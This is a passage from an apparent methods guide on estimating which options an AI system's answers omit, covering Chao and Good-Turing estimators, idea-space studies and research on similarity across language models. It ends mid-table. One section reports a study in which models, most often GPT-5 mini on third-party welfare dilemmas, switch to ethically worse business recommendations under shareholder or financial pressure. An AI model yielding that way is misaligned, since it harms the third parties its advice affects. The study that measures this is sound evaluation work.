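Chao's figure is a lower bound. To see why, let λ be the number of times that an option should appear on average across all the sets, which differs from option to option. If appearances are independent and each is fairly unlikely, an option has a probability of about e^(−λ) of never appearing, λe^(−λ) of appearing once and (λ²/2)e^(−λ) of appearing twice. Adding these up over all the options gives the expected values of f₀ (the number unseen), f₁ and f₂. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, then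 says that

(sum of λe^(−λ))² ≤ (sum of e^(−λ)) × (sum of λ²e^(−λ)),

which means f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂, so f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2f₂).

The two sides are equal only if every option has the same λ. Otherwise, the true number of unseen options is larger, sometimes far larger. Suppose the city also has 1,000 obscure options, each with a λ of 0.001. On average, 999 of them stay unseen and one appears once. That raises f₁ from 12 to 13 and the corrected estimate from 11 to 13, although 999 more options are missing.

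The bound holds on average, so the estimate from any one audit can be too high by chance. A lower bound on the number of unseen options also gives an upper bound on the share already found. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) reports both figures for a catalogue of chants. In the heat example, the six sets contain at most 24/35, or about 69 per cent, of the options.

### The chance that the next option is new

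The auditor may care less about the number of unseen options than about how likely the next answer is to contain one. This probability is the missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate of it, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of listings. In the example it is 12/48, or 25 per cent. To see where the formula comes from, remove one listing at a time and check whether the option still appears somewhere in the remaining 47. For 36 of the listings it does. For the other 12 it doesn't, so each of those would have been new if it had come last.

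*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) explains that the estimate is unbiased for a sample with one item fewer, so its bias is small. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of listings, so halving it takes four times as many listings. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites a result by Robbins that puts the average squared error below about 1/n. With 48 listings, the typical error is therefore at most about 14 percentage points, which is large next to an estimate of 25 per cent. Lee and Böhme used a genetic algorithm to search for better formulas. When there were at least as many draws as kinds of item, the formulas it found beat Good-Turing in over 96 per cent of runs, with a mean squared error about a fifth lower. That would cut a typical error of 14 points to about 12 or 13,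 so an auditor would usually gain more from adding another source.

These error bounds assume independent draws, but the eight options in one set aren't quite independent, because a source tends not to repeat an option. The missing mass also applies only to sources like those already sampled. The chance that the next option is new could be 2 per cent if it comes from a seventh language model and 40 per cent if it comes from a panel of tenants.

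The missing mass can be low even when many options are missing. In the earlier example, each of the 1,000 obscure options is so unlikely to appear that together they would make up only about 2 per cent of listings.

Repeated sampling can miss answers even when only a few are possible. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies Good-Turing to the distinct meanings in a language model's answers. In one case it considers, the second most common meaning is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. With five or more such meanings, ten answers miss an average of at least one. An auditor who sees four strategies in ten answers therefore cannot conclude that the system has only four.

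### Estimates for product ideas

*Opportunity Spaces in Innovation* (Kornish and Ulrich, 2011) is the best-known application to ideas. Kornish and Ulrich collected 1,368 ideas from students in five courses, most of whom contributed five ideas each without seeing anyone else's. In one course, 58 students proposed 290 physical products for college students, to sell for under $50. Raters read lists of about 80 ideas and marked any that were "identical or essentially identical". Two ideas counted as the same if at least 70 per cent of the raters who saw both had marked them. By this rule, 271 of the 290 ideas were different.

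To estimate the total, suppose there are T possible ideas and each is equally likely to come up. After N ideas, any particular one is still unseen with probability (1 − 1/T)^N, which is close to e^(−N/T). The expected number of different ideas is then

u = T × (1 − e^(−N/T)).

Setting u to 271 and N to 290 and solving for T gives about 2,115, with a 95 per cent interval from 1,333 to 3,333. Across the five courses, the estimates ranged from 1,103 for classroom technologies, the narrowest brief, to 2,735 for web-based products. The students had therefore found about 9 to 25 per cent, depending on the course, of the ideas that an unlimited number of similar students would produce.

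People tend not to submit the same idea twice, which could have made repeats look rarer than they were. Kornish and Ulrich simulated this self-censorship and found almost no effect, because someone with only five ideas would rarely repeat one anyway. They were more cautious about what the students had in common, because schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons would come up with different ideas for surgical instruments, and the size of the opportunity space would differ for each group.

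Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, used the same equation on GPT-4, a leading model at the time. They also asked for products for college students priced under about $50, and generated about 1,200 ideas per session. They counted an idea as a repeat if its cosine similarity to any earlier one was at least 0.8. With a basic prompt, 13.8 per cent of the ideas were repeats, and the estimated total was about 3,700. When they told the model to list short titles first, then make the ideas bolder and more different, and then describe them, repeats fell to 11.7 per cent and the estimate rose to about 4,700.

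The estimates do not establish that GPT-4 had about twice as many ideas as the students. Under the strict 0.8 threshold, a gel seat cushion and a memory foam seat cushion counted as different ideas, although Meincke and colleagues described them as almost identical. The students' ideas were also more varied, with an average similarity of 0.243, compared with 0.377 for GPT-4 with the basic prompt. In addition, GPT-4 had access to all its earlier ideas from the session, and the step-by-step prompt included an instruction that no two ideas should be the same. This reduces repeats and inflates the estimate, just as a fish count would be too high if fish learned to avoid the net after their first capture.

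Meincke and colleagues warn that their figures measure how many ideas a particular technique can reach, not how many exist. Their estimates for the two prompts differed by about 1,000, although the number of possible products for students was the same.

### Recognising the same option twice

Every estimate here depends on recognising when sources list the same option, and small mistakes have large effects. In the example with six sources, the estimated total was 35. If the auditor fails to match two of the five options that appear twice, their four listings look like four separate options, so f₁ rises to 16, f₂ falls to 3, and the estimated total rises to 56. If the auditor instead wrongly merges two pairs of options that each appear once, f₁ falls to 8, f₂ rises to 7, and the estimated total falls to about 26. Missed matches can therefore push Chao's estimate above the true total, so that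 it is no longer a lower bound.

In *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, Berenberg and Bagrow (2018) tried to estimate how many causes and effects people have in mind, using two public databases of short written entries such as "virus" and "sickness". Wikidata had 5,316 entries, ConceptNet had 12,741, and 208 were worded identically in both. From this overlap, they estimated a total of about 326,000. After they merged entries with very similar embeddings, the estimate fell to about 294,000. They chose the similarity threshold by lowering it until the program began merging causes with their own effects, a sign that it was merging too much.

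Both estimates had a margin of about 40,000 either way, which covers only sampling error. Berenberg and Bagrow doubted that the databases were independent. About a third of Wikidata's entries are capitalised, probably because many are names of things such as chemicals and events, while none of ConceptNet's entries are capitalised. Databases that concentrate on different things overlap less than independent samples would, so the true total could be well below 294,000.

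How finely ideas are distinguished affects the estimate even more than mistakes in matching do. If Kornish and Ulrich had counted two ideas as the same when half of the raters agreed, instead of 70 per cent, the course on products for students would have had 252 different ideas instead of 271. Their equation would then give a total of about 1,000, less than half the original estimate. They also grouped ideas more broadly, first by the need they met, such as carrying particular items while travelling, and then by category, such as travel. The estimates in the table allow for some ideas being more common than others.

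| Level of detail | Student products: found / estimated total | Classroom technologies: found / estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Identical ideas | 271 / 2,334 (12 per cent) | 271 / 1,192 (23 per cent) |
| Shared need | 147 / 225 (65 per cent) | 99 / 116 (85 per cent) |
| Shared category | 88 / 103 (85 per cent) | 62 / 69 (90 per cent) |

The same 290 product ideas include most of the categories but only a small fraction of the specific ideas. An audit of heat measures could easily have the same result, with nearly every broad strategy included and most specific measures missing.

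In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) found a sharper contrast when they studied prompt components, which are short instructions, such as "no filler words", that may improve a model's performance on a task. Their method can draw components from several samplers, including web searches, a language model's suggestions and edits by a prompt-optimising program. They use the corrected Chao formula to estimate how many components the samplers missed, and Good-Turing to estimate the chance that the next component drawn is new.

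To test granularity, Spangher and colleagues ran one sampler three times on each of five benchmarks, collecting 60 components per run. They matched components by word overlap, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. When a match required an overlap of at least 0.5, nearly every component was new, and the supply appeared unlimited. At 0.25, the same data gave finite estimates of the total, from about 191 components for HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, to about 550 for IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions. They conclude that whether the supply of components appears to run out depends on how finely one divides them, not on the task.

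Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that word overlap misses paraphrases, which makes the share of new components look too high. But Kornish and Ulrich used human raters, who could recognise paraphrases, and their results also depend heavily on granularity. This dependence probably carries over to policy options, even if the numbers don't.

Changing the source also changed the estimate considerably. For one benchmark, the estimate was 337 components when a small model, Qwen3-8B, proposed them and 1,061 when a frontier model did. Dropping one of the small model's three runs gave estimates from 159 to 498, depending on the run dropped. An auditor can make the same check with little extra work by leaving out each source in turn and reporting the range.

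The two studies disagree about whether unseen items are likely to be valuable. Kornish and Ulrich found no sign that unusual ideas were better. In four of their five courses, ideas that closely resembled more of the others received slightly higher ratings by at least one measure. Spangher and colleagues found that components seen once were more valuable than those seen at least three times on four of five benchmarks. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the average improvement was 0.027 for the rare components and 0.004 for the common ones. Neither result is about public policy, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the missing options are either especially good or especially bad.

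### A changing population and unequal chances

Capture-recapture also assumes a closed population, in which nothing enters or leaves between catches. An audit can violate this assumption if a new law gives the city power over rents while the audit is under way, or if one panel works with a budget limit and another doesn't. Some options will then be available to only one source, which reduces the overlap and inflates the estimate. This is another reason to give every source the same question at about the same time.

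Bad options can also inflate the estimated total. An absurd proposal is more likely than a sensible one to come from a single source, so it tends to add to f₁. If 4 of the 12 one-off options in the six-source example had failed a screen for feasibility and relevance, f₁ would have been 8 and the estimated total about 25 instead of 35. The auditor should therefore apply this screen before estimating the total.

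The assumption of equal catchability, that every option is equally likely to appear, is almost certainly false for policy options. Street trees come to mind more easily than a ban on disconnections. Suppose 20 of the 40 heat measures are obvious, with a 50 per cent chance of appearing in any set, and the other 20 are obscure, with a 5 per cent chance. Each source then lists 11 options on average, and two sources share about 5, nearly all of them obvious. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 11 × 11 / 5.05, or about 24. This is far too low because the same options are easy for both sources to find, even though the sources haven't copied each other or learned from the same documents.

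The estimate depends on whether the options that are easy for one source are also easy for the other. If the second source is equally likely to list any of the 40, the estimate is about right, however uneven the first source is. If the second source has the opposite strengths to the first, with a 50 per cent chance of listing each obscure measure and 5 per cent for each obvious one, the sets share only about 1 option and the estimate rises to 121. A specialist panel chosen because it knows what the AI system tends to miss therefore makes the estimate of unseen options too high. Such a panel may still be the best way to find excluded options, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many remain.

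Kornish and Ulrich tested this assumption by replacing equal chances with the frequencies they observed. Their estimates rose only slightly, for example from 2,115 to 2,334 for one set of student products. This is limited reassurance, because 85 per cent of the ideas in that set appeared only once. Observed frequencies can't show whether some unseen ideas are a hundred times rarer than the seen ones.

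### Whether the space of options has a size

All of these methods except Good-Turing estimate the total number of options, which may not be finite. Kornish and Ulrich accept that the number of ideas is in a sense infinite, since someone can always change a detail, such as the month a landlord rule takes effect, or suggest something only remotely connected to the question.

They reply that the total becomes finite once highly similar ideas count as one and very remote ideas are too unlikely to come up. The matching rule sets the level of detail, and the sources determine how remote the ideas get. This reply works only at some levels of detail. When Spangher and colleagues matched components finely, almost none came up twice, so their data showed no sign of a limit. An auditor who gets that result should report that no meaningful total exists at that level and try a coarser one.

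The estimate depends as much on the sources as on the subject, but it can still inform practical decisions. Suppose the city estimates that its six sources have found about 90 per cent of the broad strategies that sources like them would ever produce, but at most 69 per cent of the specific measures. Another round with similar sources would then mostly add detail, which helps the city decide when to stop collecting sets. The auditor should publish the estimate with the list of sources, the matching rule and the level of detail so that others can use it.

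Missing mass, the chance that the next listing is new, avoids part of the problem because it is well defined even if the number of possible options is infinite. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* proves that the Good-Turing estimate of missing mass remains accurate for large samples in that case. Estimating missing mass still requires deciding what counts as new.

None of these methods can detect an option that every source tends to miss. Suppose all six sources learned about heat policy from documents in English, and some useful measures are described only in Greek. Those measures have almost no chance of appearing in any set, so they add nothing to f₁, f₂ or the overlap between any two sources. The estimates would be the same whether there were fifty such measures or none. Asking the same six sources for longer lists would not help, but adding a source that reads Greek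 might.

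## Experiments that compare models with other models

A second language model is the easiest source of a comparison list. An auditor can ask it the same question within minutes, without giving it the audited system's list. Its usefulness depends on how often it lists options that the audited system leaves out.

Suppose each model omits a share q of the good options on a topic. Let φ (phi) be the correlation between their omissions, which is 0 if the models omit options independently and 1 if they always omit the same ones. The share of options that both omit is q² + φq(1 − q). Dividing this by q and subtracting the result from 1 gives, for an option that the audited system omits,

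chance that the second model lists it = (1 − q) × (1 − φ).

If two models each omit 40 per cent of the options, the second lists 60 per cent of those the first left out when φ is 0, 48 per cent when φ is 0.2, and 12 per cent when φ is 0.8. Nobody seems to have measured φ for policy options, so an auditor can only guess roughly from research on metaphors, one-word answers, forecasts and product ideas.

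### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that different models give similar answers. The researchers collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, and reported detailed results for 25 models. Each model answered every request 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of random variation. In 79 per cent of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's answers to a request was still above 0.8. Between pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, used some of the same phrases to describe a range of iPhone cases.

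Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and selected the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would have come from a single model if each model gave distinctive answers. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity when the models share training data and alignment methods.

Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the answers are concentrated, but show that these measurements exaggerate how much. They took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and counted how many had a similarity above 0.8. The share was 32 per cent when a clustering program decided which ideas were different and 20 per cent when a language model did. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61 per cent of all same-request pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.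 That is about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, and this difference is the concentration that remains after allowing for the exaggeration.

The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 sources with really different approaches.

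The most striking example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a set of metaphors about time, which Jiang and colleagues described as forming two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". The 750 metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from newer Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models do not fit this description. According to labels from the language model they used, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river, 18.4 per cent to a sculptor, 16.4 per cent to a pickpocket and 13.6 per cent to a weaver. Some answers made several comparisons. Many other comparisons were rare, including 23 that each appeared in fewer than seven answers. The pattern was similar in 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues shared. A river appeared in 90.2 per cent of those and weaving in only 3.3 per cent, but the labels included 144 different comparisons.

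Time was also a favourable example for the hivemind claim. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 topics, including love, travel and food, and each model's answers varied least when the topic was time.

A long tail is more useful to an auditor than two clusters, because the auditor can find rarer options in it. But one answer from a second model is unlikely to contain them. Two answers drawn at random from the 750 will both mention a river about 65 per cent of the time (0.805²). The auditor needs many answers or long lists, and some models are much more likely than others to provide lists. Most of the tail came from five of the 15 models.

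Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether every model has the same tail, a question that matters more to an auditor than the share of rivers. A second model can supply options that the first would almost never produce if their tails differ, but if the tails are the same, it adds nothing that more answers from the first would not.

### What rewording the request changes

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, all of which increased the spread of the metaphors, but mostly within each model. The most effective, a request to write as a startling poet, raised one measure of spread by 66 per cent within the average model but by only 26 per cent between the models' average answers. Another measure of the difference between models did not increase.

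Telling a second model to be original therefore makes its answers more varied, but does much less to make them differ from the first model's. Some of the extra variety may not be useful. The labeller could not classify 20 per cent of the answers to the plain request, and between 39 and 45 per cent of the answers to the strongest rewordings. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the rewordings made the answers worse.

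They leave open whether the hivemind is real, mainly because nobody has collected human answers to the same requests. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and people might choose it as often as models do. They ran a small pilot with paid online participants but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

Jiang and colleagues do not seem to have published a separate reply, but the current text of their paper is milder than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote. It describes two "visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional picture, notes that answers to unrelated requests are not a matched baseline, and calls sampling methods an important part of the solution. It still reports a pronounced hivemind effect.

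### One-word answers

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoids the problems with embeddings by asking for one-word answers and counting identical ones. He put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, eight times each. Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees and hammer 95 per cent of the tools. When asked just to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. For 28 of the 96 requests, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the responses.

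When models didn't give the most popular answer, they mostly gave the same alternative. For example, 91 per cent of the answers to "name a condiment" that weren't ketchup were mustard. A second model may therefore offer nothing unusual even when its answer differs from the first model's most common one.

Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are, given the other models' answers. If a share p of the other models' answers are "oak", answering "oak" scores −log₂ p bits. An answer that half of the other models gave therefore scores 1 bit, and one that a quarter gave scores 2 bits. A small correction keeps answers that no other model gave from scoring infinity. The model's score is the average over all its answers.

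The averages for groups of models are useful for choosing a rival:

| Group of models | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Large US laboratories (53 models) | 1.54 |
| Enterprise models (7) | 1.56 |
| Chinese laboratories (27) | 1.59 |
| Small open models (11) | 2.33 |
| Models tuned by hobbyists or to play a persona (6) | 2.50 |

Replacing an American assistant with a Chinese one gains almost nothing on this test. Using a lightly trained or persona-tuned model gains nearly one bit, which means its answers are about half as common among the other models.

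Unusual answers can also be wrong. Microsoft's Phi-4 had by far the highest score, at 5.30 bits, and 32 per cent of its answers came from no other model. Parikh checked 22 of these answers and found that 15 were valid. Most of the others did not belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather. Much of the difference between the unusual models and the rest came from random sampling. When Parikh made the unusual models give their most probable answer each time, most of them became more like the other models. An auditor who uses such a model should therefore sample it many times and screen the results.

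A few models had stable preferences of their own. Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" for cheese and "mango" for fruit in all eight runs. This kind of difference is useful in a comparison model because it doesn't depend on chance, but an update may remove it. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.30 bits, compared with 1.76 for Fable 5.

These results come from one-word answers, so they probably overstate how much long lists overlap. Two models that both answer "oak" when asked for one tree might produce quite different lists when asked for twenty.

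### Whether newer models are more alike

If models are converging, a rival model that supplied missing options last year may supply fewer now. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used the same 100 requests as Jiang and colleagues, along with a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses for objects such as a shoe. For each request, they measured the distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between answers from different companies' models.

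On the creativity test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the 100 requests, it fell only slightly, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check whether the trend depended on a few models, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each company, and the distance fell every time.

These results come from one answer per model per request. For the creativity test, Patel and colleagues also turned each model's whole list of uses into a single embedding, so two lists could become closer because models now write lists in a similar way, even if the uses differ.

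Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found that different measures can show opposite trends in how similar models' answers are. They followed five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026. The distance between different models' answers fell by 10.0 per cent when they compared embeddings of whole answers, but rose by 9.6 per cent when they matched individual sentences in one answer with sentences in the other. In a test on 90 pairs of answers, the sentence measure had a rank correlation of 0.61 with human judgements of shared meaning, against 0.42 for whole-answer embeddings.

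An audit compares individual options, so the sentence measure is probably more relevant. But it may have risen partly because the lengths of models' answers now vary more. The difference in length between models grew by 31.5 per cent between 2024 and 2026, and a long answer will contain sentences that have no match in a short one. Qiu and colleagues followed mostly small models, while Patel and colleagues included the leading commercial ones. Together, the two studies do not establish whether models' options are converging or diverging.

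Parikh's one-word test was also inconclusive. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist over successive releases, but Claude models became less conformist in their fifth generation. He found no overall trend after allowing for differences between large and small versions.

Qiu and colleagues also provide a rough measure of what switching models achieves at any one time. On the sentence measure, two answers to a request were 0.263 apart on average if they came from the same model and 0.321 apart if they came from different models. Two answers drawn at random from all the requests were 0.559 apart. Switching models therefore moved an answer about a fifth of the way from a repeat to an unrelated text:

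(0.321 − 0.263) / (0.559 − 0.263) ≈ 0.20.

With whole-answer embeddings, the fraction was about a tenth. No relevant answer could reach a fraction of one, so these fractions understate the benefit, but they suggest that another answer from a different model is only moderately more informative than another from the same model.

### Shared mistakes

Questions with known answers test independence more directly, because two models that make the same mistake clearly share a weakness. *Artificial Hivemind* could not determine whether similar answers were a fault, since models that compare time to a river may be choosing the best metaphor.

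*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests when both are wrong. On a question with four choices, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The models' errors were substantially correlated, and more so for more accurate models. An auditor who picks the two best models on a leaderboard may therefore get two that tend to make the same errors.

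*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for each of the other two pairs. The average was 0.77, and it barely changed when questions whose answers might have been in the training data were removed. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

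To see what such a correlation does to a panel, suppose an auditor averages k forecasts whose errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ (rho) with one another. The average is as accurate as one based on

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Three models with ρ = 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with ρ = 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

These numbers don't transfer directly to option lists. Some of the correlation between forecasting errors is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, whereas two models that overlook the landlord rule could each have listed it. If omissions were as correlated as these forecasting errors, φ would be 0.77, and a second model that omits 40 per cent of the options would list only about 14 per cent of those the first one omitted.

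There is only weak evidence that using models from different companies helps a lot. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) adjusts for how often each model agrees with itself when asked the same thing twice. Two models from rival laboratories agreed with each other 75 per cent as often as they agreed with themselves, and the figure for three variants from a single company was similar. This contradicted the paper's prediction that models from the same company would be especially alike. Parikh did find that related models share some rare answers, but only when he pooled whole families, because eight answers per request were too few to compare individual pairs.

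### Pools, personas and bolder ideas

An auditor can combine several models or change how a single model generates options. Terwiesch and colleagues tested both approaches on their task of inventing products for college students. The models they used date from March 2023 to February 2025, so the exact scores are out of date, but the comparison between methods is still useful. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between the ideas in a set of 100, so a higher score means a more varied set. A more varied set does not necessarily contain the options missing from the list being audited.

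| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Pool from four companies' models | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the best single model | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o drafting, then revising for variety | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with a random Shakespeare sonnet | 0.686 |
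| GPT-4o with a plain request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o making existing ideas bolder, twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o giving one idea per conversation | 0.452 |

The pool contained 25 ideas from each of four models. The difference between its score and the students' could be due to chance, but the pool scored only 0.007 higher than the best single model. The four models' scores averaged about 0.736, and about a quarter of the pairs in the pool were two ideas from the same model, so two ideas from different models must have been about 0.77 apart on average. Mixing models therefore increased the distance between ideas slightly.

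Picking a good single model achieved nearly as much as pooling, but a model's release date or reputation was a poor guide to which model to pick. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, reasons step by step before answering. It scored 0.495, the lowest of the single models compared, and a disproportionate number of its ideas were desk organisers.

Random personas raised GPT-4o's score almost as much as pooling ideas from four vendors' models. Terwiesch and colleagues gave it 20 invented characters, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, and asked for 100 ideas for each. Design constraints, such as requiring the product to fold flat to fit in an envelope, also helped. The sonnets added about as much randomness to the request but had little effect, which suggests that additions must be relevant to the task. Increasingly strange characters moved the ideas further from the students'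 ideas, but the new ideas still clustered together, and the results did not keep improving.

In a heat audit, the personas could be a tenant in a top-floor flat, a night nurse, a roofer and a landlord. The constraints could be "no new spending" or "must work during a power cut". These adaptations of a product study are untested, but they should take little effort to try.

Repeatedly asking for bolder ideas made them more alike. GPT-4o made each of 100 ideas bolder, then did so again, and many of them ended up involving scents. It probably has a few standard ways of making a product seem bold and applied them to everything. An auditor who keeps asking a model to be more radical may get a similar result, such as a list in which every heat measure includes an app.

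Starting a new conversation for every idea gave the lowest score, because GPT-4o had no record of its earlier ideas and kept suggesting similar products. An auditor still needs fresh conversations to measure how often a system lists an option, but should ask for a full list in each one.

Asking GPT-4o for ten times as many ideas also helped, but it cut the average distance to the students' ideas by about 12 per cent and the largest distance by only about 7 per cent. The average was still falling at 1,000 ideas, but the largest distance is more relevant to an audit, which is meant to find the options that are hardest to reach.

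### The same model before alignment training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it further, including with alignment training, to follow instructions and behave as they want. The base model's list is a natural comparison for finding any options that disappeared during this second stage, because the base model differs from the finished system in little else.

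*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) compares the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Park wrote 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, tests find contamination in a company's food that is below the legal limit but rising. The company can either continue production and monitor the contamination or halt production and find the source. Option B, which in this example is halting production, is always the one that alignment training should favour. Park gave the models each dilemma 50 times in neutral terms and 50 times under each of three pressures: shareholders' interests, a financial crisis and competition.

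He then asks how far a model's behaviour would have to move before it recommended option A more often than not. If the model recommends B with probability p₀ in the neutral case, the reversal threshold is

½ ln(0.5 / p₀) + ½ ln(0.5 / (1 − p₀)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between a 50-50 split and the model's usual behaviour. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. The threshold is 0.51 nats when p₀ is 0.90, 1.61 when it is 0.99 and 2.76 when it is 0.999. Raising p₀ from 0.90 to 0.999 therefore makes the recommendation more than five times as hard to reverse by this measure.

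Park proposes that the developer's training leaves the model a limited budget for departing from its usual behaviour, and that no rewording of the request will reverse a recommendation whose threshold exceeds that budget. Nobody outside the developer can observe the budget, and the threshold is only another way of expressing p₀. As evidence that the threshold matters, Park reports that recommendations with higher thresholds were harder to reverse. In the trained Llama model, pressure reversed the recommendation in two of the four dilemmas with thresholds below 0.3 nats and in none of the nine above 1 nat.

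The base model initially favoured option B in 10 of the 20 dilemmas, and the trained version in 19. In the dilemmas where each model initially favoured B, pressure reversed the base model's recommendation in 20 of 30 cases (66.7 per cent) and the trained version's in 5 of 57 (8.8 per cent). Some of the base model's reversals may be noise, since many of its recommendations started out close to 50-50. Park also tested two commercial models. GPT-5 mini reversed its recommendation in 25 per cent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.7 per cent.

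These two models differed most in dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, where GPT-5 mini reversed under pressure in 78 per cent of cases and Claude in 11 per cent. Neither reversed in dilemmas about honesty or physical safety. Models from two vendors can therefore share a firm preference on one subject and differ greatly on another, so an auditor should test the models' independence on the subject of the audit.

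In a second experiment, both Llama versions ranked the interests of five groups in decisions such as cutting costs. The base model put shareholders first 69 per cent of the time and customers first 8 per cent. After further training, it put shareholders first 28 per cent of the time and customers first 42 per cent. The training had replaced one set of priorities with another, so a base model is not a neutral standard either.

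Park tests choices between given options and rankings of given groups. He doesn't ask the models to generate a list, and a model that firmly rejects an option when someone names it might still include it in a list. His design could be adapted to compare lists from a base model and its trained version. Suppose that, with the same prompt, the base model includes the landlord rule in 12 of 100 lists and the trained version includes it in none. The later training would then be a likely cause of the omission, which a comparison with an unrelated model could not show. For the leading commercial systems, usually only the developer can run this test, because outsiders have no access to the base model.

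If neither version lists the rule, the auditor learns little, because both learned from the same text. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, give a reason to expect such shared omissions. They found that answers were already very similar after the first stage of instruction training, and then looked for the same preferences in base models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B already had one of these preferences, and a few words in the style of an assistant were enough to bring it out. When they gave it the plain opening "Here is a metaphor about time" to complete, it compared time to things as varied as rubber bands and worms. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87 per cent of the metaphors compared time to a river.

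Fortier and colleagues also tried to teach the model unlikely metaphors during instruction training. After one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still preferred to compare it to a river. It started using the sandwich metaphor only after five to seven copies of the example, whereas one example was enough to strengthen a metaphor it already favoured. They tested only metaphors, and only on five topics, but the result suggests that later training often amplifies gaps that the original training text created.

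An auditor who uses a base model for comparison should therefore give it plain text to continue, such as the opening of a report on heat measures, rather than a chat-style prompt. The auditor should give the trained version the same opening, because otherwise a difference between the two lists might come from the prompt.

### Choosing a rival model

The most independent choice is probably a model from a different family, either a base model given a plain opening or an open model with little assistant training. Parikh's results favour such models over another large company's assistant, and those of Fortier and colleagues suggest why a plain opening helps. These models produce more nonsense to screen out, and the auditor needs many samples from them. The auditor should ask for long lists and vary the persona or the constraints between requests.

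A mainstream assistant from another company is the easier choice and will usually write clearer options, but it is likely to share many of the audited system's omissions. Adding a third and fourth such assistant helps less than one might expect. Choosing them from different countries doesn't help much, and choosing the most accurate ones may even hurt. Another version of the audited model is a poor source of unfamiliar options, but the model's base version is the best comparison for finding out whether later training removed an option.

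A model that can search the web or read documents the audited system has not used should also be more independent, because it has different information. There is little evidence for this. The only search-based model in Parikh's test scored 2.03 bits, higher than the average for any group of mainstream assistants.

The auditor can also measure independence directly in a small trial. The heat menu lacked 13 options from its reference set. If one candidate lists two of the 13 and another lists five in the same number of attempts, the second is the better rival for this subject, whatever their scores on general tests. The 13 options have to come from sources other than the two candidates. If they all come from language models, a candidate that resembles those models will have an advantage, and finding an option that all of them missed will not raise a candidate's score.

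## Experiments that compare models with samples of people

Language models may overlook the same options because they learned from much the same text, so an auditor can ask people instead. People have read less than a model, but some have first-hand experience of the problem, such as spending July in a top-floor flat. Researchers have used samples of people to measure what share of people's ideas models also produce, and to test whether the ideas that models miss are worth having.

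### How much of the human range models reach

Yang and colleagues compared people and models on three tasks: listing uses for a rope, naming ten words that differ as much as possible in meaning, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words. They randomly split the human responses into a reference sample and a held-out sample of equal size, with 2,000 responses in each for the rope and fan fiction tasks and 500 in each for the word lists. They measured how much of the reference sample the held-out responses covered, and how much an equal number of responses from each model covered. They averaged the results over 50 random splits.

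The five models were open and small by current standards, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each ran at low and high settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words.

| Share of the reference sample covered (per cent) | Rope uses | Word lists | Fan fiction |
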